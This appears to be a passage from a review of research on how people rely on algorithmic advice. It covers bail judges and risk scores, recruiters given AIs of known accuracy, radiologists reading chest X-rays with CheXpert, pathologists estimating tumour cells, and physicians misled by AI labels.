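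It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes. Courts record whether a released defendant misses court or gets arrested, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100. An algorithm with the same release rate would choose the 80 with the lowest risk scores, including some whom the judge detained, so the records cannot directly show how all 80 would have behaved.

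Angelova and her colleagues worked around this by comparing judges. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges roughly at random, so the judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their results show roughly how such a group behaves when free. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests) among the people that judge released. They fitted a line and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, which gave an estimate of the algorithm's results at any judge's release rate.

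Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate separates leniency from skill. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but wants to release more people will often override its recommendations, yet will have the same misconduct rate as an algorithm set to release that many. In this comparison, a judge does worse than the algorithm only by choosing the wrong people to release.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released later missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

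These results depend on the extended line. With no assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. The comparison with random choice is less certain, since the estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the estimate of 90%.

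### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did worse in the first half of their cases also tended to do worse in the second.

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and used the facts in the score in almost the same way. The two groups differed in what Schoeffer and colleagues call the quality of reliance, not its quantity. A generally low opinion of the algorithm therefore cannot explain why some judges did so much worse than others.

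Private information, the facts a judge sees but the algorithm does not use, explains more. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely than the better judges to release defendants for whom court staff had noted warning signs, even though those signs do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race.

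Weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case before them. After they heard a case involving a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants did not detectably fall, which suggests that the extra caution was misplaced.

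Other aims seem less important here than in sentencing, because the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about some misconduct than others, but when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also accept more misconduct in exchange for racial fairness, but those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

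The survey asked judges which facts mattered to them but did not ask how accurate they thought the algorithm was. Their behaviour suggests most took the algorithm seriously, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain. The weaker judges may have had a reasonable opinion of the algorithm but overestimated what they could add to it.

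### Randomised trials of a bail score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether giving judges a score changes what they do. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. Court staff calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year.

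The score made almost no difference overall. The judge released defendants without requiring cash in 74% of cases with the score and 75% without it. About 27% of defendants committed a new offence when the judge had the score, and 28% when the judge did not. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

This result could occur if a judge distrusted the score or already knew most of what it contained. Even without seeing the score, the Dane County judge set stricter conditions for defendants with higher scores. Imai and colleagues also found that the recommendations may have been too severe unless one considers new crimes very serious. A judge who considered them less serious could have good reason to reject a recommendation while believing the prediction behind it.

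The same score had more effect in a later trial in Utah. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the score came with a recommendation to release the defendant without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation overrode it and demanded cash in about 72% of cases. Judges who did not see it demanded cash from about 80% of similar defendants.

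Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, not whether cash bail would change it. With or without cash bail, some defendants would offend and some would not. For others, cash bail might prevent a crime or even lead to one. A judge who thinks cash bail prevents crime may demand it from a defendant whom the score correctly rates as low-risk. This override would not reflect a low opinion of the score, though the judge may be wrong about bail.

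### Elections and blame

Judges may also face public anger if they release someone against a recommendation to detain and that person commits a crime, but they seldom face it for detaining someone unnecessarily. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Fear of blame explains this better than a change in their opinion of the algorithm, which is unlikely to have risen before the election and fallen straight after it.

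A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect, because it gives the judge some protection from blame if things go wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions of risk had not changed. Because the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, Albright suggests that the recommendations worked by making a mistaken release less damaging to the judge.

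## Recruiters told how accurate their AI was

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) told professional recruiters how accurate their AI was and studied how they used it. This is a more direct approach than that of the bail studies, which did not ask judges how accurate they thought the algorithm was. He expected a more accurate AI to make recruiters less careful, perhaps enough to make their decisions worse. People could then do worse with a better aid even if they had an accurate view of it.

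### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Each application showed the candidate's name and buttons that opened sections of the CV.

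As with detained defendants, nobody normally learns how rejected candidates would have done. This experiment avoided the problem by using data from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test. Recruiters were right to interview anyone who had scored above a certain threshold and to turn down anyone below it.

Each recruiter received either no AI or one of three, chosen at random. The first AI gave the right recommendation for about 75% of candidates, the second for about 85%, and the third for all of them. The first two came from an earlier project in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict maths ability. Recruiters learned their AI's accuracy from the instructions, which described the perfect AI as right in more than 99% of cases.

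Everyone judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with whatever help they had been randomly assigned. They were told after each of these 12 whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the other 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, each AI group's figure is the average without AI plus the difference Dell'Acqua estimated for that group.

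| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often, so they took at least some notice of quality. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, a difference far too large to be chance. But they did not click significantly more often, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about the recommendation rather than reading more of the CV.

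The paper's best-known result is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is larger on the second measure, which also includes recruiters' confidence in each decision, from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a correct one made with extreme confidence. This difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications).

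Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, but the second can rise without any decision improving. Recruiters rated their confidence on a five-step scale. If someone who is right 75% of the time becomes one step more confident in every decision, they gain a point on each correct decision and lose a point on each wrong one, so their average score rises by half a point. The two groups differed by only about 0.2 points, so the recruiters with the 75% AI may just have been more confident, perhaps because they had spent longer on each application.

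### Why a better AI might get less checking

People may do less checking of their own when they have an aid's answer, an effect called effort crowd-out. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured it among people checking facts with an AI. Dell'Acqua's paper includes a mathematical model of how effort crowd-out could lead people to make worse decisions with a better AI.

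In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores, and a number a sets how strong this tendency is. The probability density of a score s is a × s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a × (1 − s)^(a−1) for a bad one. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

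s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

A recruiter who accepts everyone scoring above 0.5 and rejects everyone else is right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a. This is 75% when a = 2, 87.5% when a = 3 and 96.9% when a = 5.

The recruiter can also check a candidate, which always reveals the truth but takes effort, valued at C on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate is greater than C. If C = 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever they are less than 90% sure after seeing the score.

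When a = 2, the chance that a candidate is good equals the score, so the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of candidates. The AI misjudges 5% of the remaining 20%, so 1% of all decisions are wrong. When a = 3, the recruiter needs to check only scores between 0.25 and 0.75, or 41% of candidates. The AI misjudges only 2.6% of the unchecked candidates, but there are about three times as many of them, so 1.6% of all decisions are wrong.

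| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share checked | Accuracy of recruiter with AI | Accuracy minus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

As the AI improves, accuracy falls at first, then rises again. Dell'Acqua proves that this U-shaped curve can occur. The recruiter in the model knows exactly how good the AI is and is better off with each improvement, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose. But an employer who cares only about accuracy would prefer the 75% AI to the 87.5% one.

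In the model, people put in the most effort when they have no AI. But in the experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI and the perfect AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters without one, and those with the 75% AI spent 50% longer. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, which the model does not predict, and there is little sign that the better ones made them work less.

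### When underrating the AI helps

The model also implies that people make more accurate decisions if they think the AI is worse than it is. If the AI is right 87.5% of the time but the recruiter thinks it is right 75% of the time, they will check everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, or 73% of candidates instead of 41%. Their accuracy rises from 98.4% to 99.9%, but their payoff falls from 0.94 to 0.93 because the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the extra checking.

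Overrating the AI has the opposite effect. If a recruiter thinks an AI with 75% accuracy is right 87.5% of the time, they check only half the candidates, and their own accuracy drops from 99.0% to 93.8%. Their payoff falls to 0.89, slightly less than they would get by checking everyone without AI.

Dell'Acqua points out that underrating the AI can never reduce accuracy in his model, because checking is infallible. In the example, the recruiter who underrates the AI checks an extra 32% of candidates, and the AI is right about 95.5% of these. If the recruiter relies on their own judgement and it is less accurate than that, the extra checks reduce accuracy. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time in the experiment, so underrating a good AI could easily have harmed their decisions. Underrating a statistical model did harm the decisions of many of the forecasters who bet on themselves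 instead.

Dell'Acqua expects that if checking is fallible, accuracy would still dip as the AI improves but end up higher than it began, so the curve would look more like a J than a U.

### Paying people to check

An employer could try to offset effort crowd-out by paying for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a worker gets a bonus b for each correct answer, and that checking costs effort worth c and always catches a mistake. The worker can't tell in advance which answers are doubtful. If the AI is right with probability p, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus from p to 1, so it is worthwhile only if

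b × (1 − p) ≥ c, or b ≥ c / (1 − p)

The bonus must be at least four times the cost of checking when the AI is right 75% of the time, nearly seven times at 85%, and 100 times at 99%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version, in which workers can choose how much effort to make. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting workers to make any given effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%.

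Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work, a company facing it might reasonably delay the AI, use it without human checks and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one. Checking is cheaper if the AI's weaknesses are predictable, because workers can focus on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

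### Better off asleep

Popular accounts of the experiment have overstated its result. Recruiters did slightly better with the 85% AI than with none, but Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) quotes this passage and calculates the scores from the paper's main table. They are 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, the same figures as in the table above.

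Collins argues that the experiment is a better case for removing the recruiters than for giving them a worse AI. The 85% AI would have scored more than ten points higher alone than it did with a recruiter, while recruiters with the 75% AI scored about the same as that AI alone. On this view, the recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little.

The rates in the table support him. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate overruled 26 of every 100 recommendations. To end up with 74.4% of decisions correct, they must have overruled about 18 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, which is about half of the AI's mistakes. They did this even though they had been told in the instructions that the AI's few mistakes involved candidates who were close calls.

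Recruiters with the 75% AI overruled 47 of its recommendations in every 100 and got 75.4% of decisions right. By the same calculation, they must have caught nearly 24 of its 25 mistakes while overruling 23 correct recommendations. People who are wrong 28% of the time on their own seem unlikely to spot 95% of an AI's mistakes, so one of the published figures for this group may be wrong.

Even recruiters with the perfect AI overruled 15% of its recommendations, and they were wrong every time. They had read that it was almost always right and had practised with it on eight applications without seeing it fail. They may not have believed this, or they may have overruled it for another reason, such as feeling that they were paid to use their own judgement. The final questionnaire included questions about whether recruiters trusted the AI and thought they could improve on it, but the paper does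 not report their answers.

Some of the paper's other conclusions also have weak support. Recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed recruiters without AI by 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, which gives little support to Dell'Acqua's claim that they learned to work with it better and improved. He also attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points from it while the others gained 0.4, but the difference between these gains is smaller than its margin of error.

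### Belief and quality changed together

The recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some". They also said the company was "very pleased" with the first and "pleased" with the second. Collins suspects that some of these words had an effect and the numbers did not. If he is right, an employer could keep recruiters alert by describing a good AI less enthusiastically, without making it any worse. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy again, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear.

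Recruiters who read that their AI was more accurate also received better recommendations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their beliefs from the effect of the advice. They probably learned little about the difference from practice, because over eight applications an 85% accurate AI makes 1.2 mistakes on average and a 75% accurate AI makes 2. To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same recommendations and change only the description of the AI.

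In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Only some of them were told its accuracy, so comparing people who had the same AI isolates the effect of that information. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw in practice both affected their trust. But He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that helping people understand the stated accuracy did not necessarily make them rely on the AI more appropriately.

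### Sceptics and the AI's mistakes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that sceptics caught more of an AI's mistakes, as we would expect if low expectations make people check more. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked, for each table, whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

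A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The sceptics had an advantage because the AI was wrong so often. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's figures for four of them were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches ten percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast does, but also rejects ten points more of the right ones. The sceptic's accuracy would be 1.4 points higher with four wrong figures in seven, but 7 points lower with an AI that is right 85% of the time.

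Beck and colleagues also did not assign people their attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful readers. They tried to influence first impressions by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how people handled the other seven. Workers may have judged each figure separately, or they may not have noticed how accurate the AI was. Dietvorst's forecasters did lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but they had learned the true results, whereas these workers had to spot the errors themselves.

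When workers had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 or because workers were already trying.

More effort could not have fixed all the workers' mistakes. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A worker with a low opinion of the AI might have checked that figure more carefully and still rejected it.

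## Radiologists given AI readings of chest X-rays

A radiologist who reads an X-ray with an AI has two opinions to combine, their own and the AI's. Knowing the accuracy of each isn't enough to combine them well, because both come from the same image and may rest on the same evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists did this. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make their readings more accurate on average.

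### Four ways to read an X-ray

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of them worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They used a slider to give the probability that a patient had each of several conditions, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs.

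Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can help answer questions that the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy area could be fluid, pus or blood, but a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition without using clinical histories.

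The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read the X-rays of 60 different patients, 15 with each of the four sets of information. In the second, the 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays with all four sets, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap, called a washout, was meant to let them forget their earlier readings. It seems to have worked, because they moved towards the AI's predictions when they saw those predictions in the current session, but not when they had seen them only in an earlier one. In the third version, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

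### A standard set by five specialists

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. The five saw the X-ray and the clinical history, and estimated the probability of each condition. A condition counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Medical records could not serve as the standard, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist for only some patients.

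Five specialists can all make the same mistake. They were also often unsure or divided. For about 30% of the verdicts on the two main conditions, their average was too close to 50% to rule out an even split.

The AI's measured accuracy depends on the standard used to decide which patients have a condition. Agarwal and colleagues scored each reader by how often they gave a patient with a condition a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. But when the researchers used the average reading of the other participants as the standard, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists, or 48% if those readings came from the X-ray alone. This is not clearly a better standard, because participants may agree with each other due to shared habits, but it leaves some doubt about whether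 the AI was better than most of the radiologists.

A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so each contained some information that the other lacked. A radiologist who combined the two well could have scored higher than either alone.

### Help in some cases, harm in others

The table shows the average effects of the AI and the clinical history. Error is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, so a 30% probability for an absent condition is an error of 30 points. The times do not include the third version.

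| | X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Error | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists moved nearly a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions, but their error rose slightly, though the rise could easily be chance. Under the other standards that Agarwal and colleagues tried, the AI's effect ranged from reducing error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9.

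Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' error by 4%. Part of this reduction may be because the specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, which would make radiologists who saw it more likely to agree with them. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray.

The AI improved some readings and worsened others, and these effects cancelled out on average. Readings improved when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%) and got worse when the probability was intermediate. Few cases had a prediction above 80%, so the experiment shows little about how radiologists respond to confident predictions that a condition is present.

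The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were confident that a condition was absent. This pattern is less certain, because radiologists sometimes give a very low probability by chance and would tend to give a higher one on a second reading, even without an AI. Since most of the conditions were absent, that increase alone would look like harm from the AI. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction for a given X-ray doesn't change.

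### How much weight the AI's reading gets

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds: a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears when the condition is present than when it is absent. In the model, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction ends up with

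log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

A radiologist who combined the AI's prediction with their own reading perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to that reading. The model allows for two departures from this. One is automation neglect, which here means giving the AI less weight than one's own reading (b < d). The other is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

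The best-fitting version included both mistakes, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With these weights, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap. When the researchers first adjusted the unaided readings to match how often the conditions were really present, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

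### Counting the same shadow twice

Automation neglect wastes information, but it cannot by itself make an aid harmful. Suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI adds new evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. If the radiologist gives this evidence half its proper weight, they multiply the odds by only 4 and arrive at 1 to 1, or 50%. This change is too small, but it is in the right direction. If it is enough to change their decision, the full change would have been enough too, so they never switch from a better decision to a worse one. Agarwal and colleagues' proof of this assumes that radiologists give their own reading its full weight, which is only approximately true, since the estimated weight is 0.88 rather than 1.

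Ignoring the overlap between their evidence and the AI's can make doctors overconfident. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray. A doctor sees a shadow and puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also gives odds of 4 to 1, based on the same shadow. Its reading adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 80%. But a doctor who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or about 94%.

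With the estimated weights, the doctor in this example would arrive at 83%, because giving the AI too little weight cancels most of the double counting. Persuading the doctor to give the AI full weight would make the answer worse, unless the doctor also learned to allow for the overlap.

Double counting can also change a decision. The specialists judged the two main conditions present about 15% of the time. Suppose a radiologist and a well-calibrated AI both see a faint shadow and both give a 30% chance, which is the right answer. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent takes it as further evidence for the condition, because 30% is twice the usual rate. With the estimated weights, they end up at 37%. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if an unnecessary follow-up were half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which makes follow-up worthwhile above about 33%. So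 the radiologist orders a follow-up that the correct estimate of 30% would not justify, even though the AI's prediction was accurate.

This may be why middling predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, but ideal reasoners would have lowered theirs. A middling prediction can be evidence against a condition if the radiologist has seen signs that would normally lead the AI to give a higher probability.

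Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by using the model to sort the readings by how someone who ignores the overlap would change their assessment. In 23% of readings, such a person would move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' error rose by 4.2 points. In 25%, they would move in the right direction without going too far, and error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52%, they would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and error rose by 3.2 points. These changes almost cancel out. However, the sorting depends partly on the radiologists' unaided readings, so flukes in those readings may account for some of the differences.

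### Wrong beliefs or wrong reasoning

Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether radiologists had wrong beliefs about the AI or had accurate beliefs but combined the evidence badly. A radiologist who wrongly believes that the AI relies on different features of the X-ray than they do could reason perfectly from that belief and still treat one shadow as two separate pieces of evidence.

A low general opinion of the AI seems an unlikely explanation. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. About 60% had used AI for radiology before. In a survey at the end, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate. They also had to answer a question correctly to show they knew the AI used only the X-ray.

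But radiologists could know that the AI looks at the same image without knowing how often it makes the same mistakes as they do, which the training did not teach directly. Researchers could test what the radiologists believed by asking them what the AI would probably predict in cases where they themselves were wrong. The answer matters because information about shared mistakes could correct a wrong belief, but might not help radiologists who already know about the overlap and don't adjust for it. More effort may not help either, since offering a random subset of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference to their error.

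The AI improved the readings of 48% of the radiologists. Radiologists' experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. This suggests that radiologists' beliefs about themselves play some part, although those who judge themselves well may also differ in other ways.

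### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out how a hospital should divide the readings between radiologists and the AI. In their scheme, a computer uses the AI's prediction to determine whether to accept it, send the X-ray to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or send it to one who does. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and that the AI is free, and they tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

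For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. When that cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction improves radiologists' readings when the AI is confident that the condition is absent, but the AI alone does even better in those cases. When the prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing it. An assisted radiologist is therefore the best choice in few cases.

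The division of cases would be different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. They would always benefit from seeing the AI's prediction, and assisted radiologists would read many more of the cases once a missed diagnosis cost over $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only have confirmed its answer.

The scheme considers one condition at a time, but a radiologist normally looks for many in the same image. Radiologists who know they receive only the doubtful cases may read them differently. The recommendation applies to people with little experience of this AI, who might use it better with practice or training.

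Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, has also argued for dividing the work. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an editorial in which he and the physician Eric Topol call for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar said the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

An aid can reduce people's average error and still lead them to abandon correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. The AI was very accurate on about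 half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. When they had only ten seconds per image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert corrected a mistake by following the AI's correct advice. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

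The 7% rate understates how easily wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement, because it is a share of all estimates rather than only those where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. But nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so we can't tell whether some of the experts would have changed their minds anyway, in either direction.

Rosbach and colleagues estimated that, in their final answers, the pathologists gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. These figures aren't directly comparable with the lower weight that radiologists gave their AI, because one set describes an average of percentages and the other describes odds. The pathologists also looked at each image again. If the second look made their estimates more accurate, they would have moved towards an accurate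 AI's estimate even if they had ignored it.

The experts moved their estimates less towards the AI's when its estimate was worse than their own, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. Those with more experience relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experienced experts trust their own judgement more, but did not ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was. Relying on it less would also have meant missing some of its good advice.

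### Physicians who saw their patients recover

The radiologists never learned whether their readings were right. People who see the outcomes of their decisions might notice when an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians decided whether to give an imaginary drug to patients with an imaginary disease.

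Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each group. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

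| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, doing so would have harmed real patients. A typical physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones, so about five more of the "less sensitive" patients failed to recover.

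Physicians had some reason to keep believing the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, a gap of 14 percentage points or more between the recovery rates would arise by chance about a third of the time. Similar rates were therefore only weak evidence that the groups were the same, and a physician who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably still expect some difference.

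Rating a useless drug as moderately effective is harder to defend, because physicians in the second experiment saw the same recovery rate among about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones. But the AI may not have caused this mistake. No group of physicians did the task without labels for comparison, and earlier research has found that people often believe a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway.

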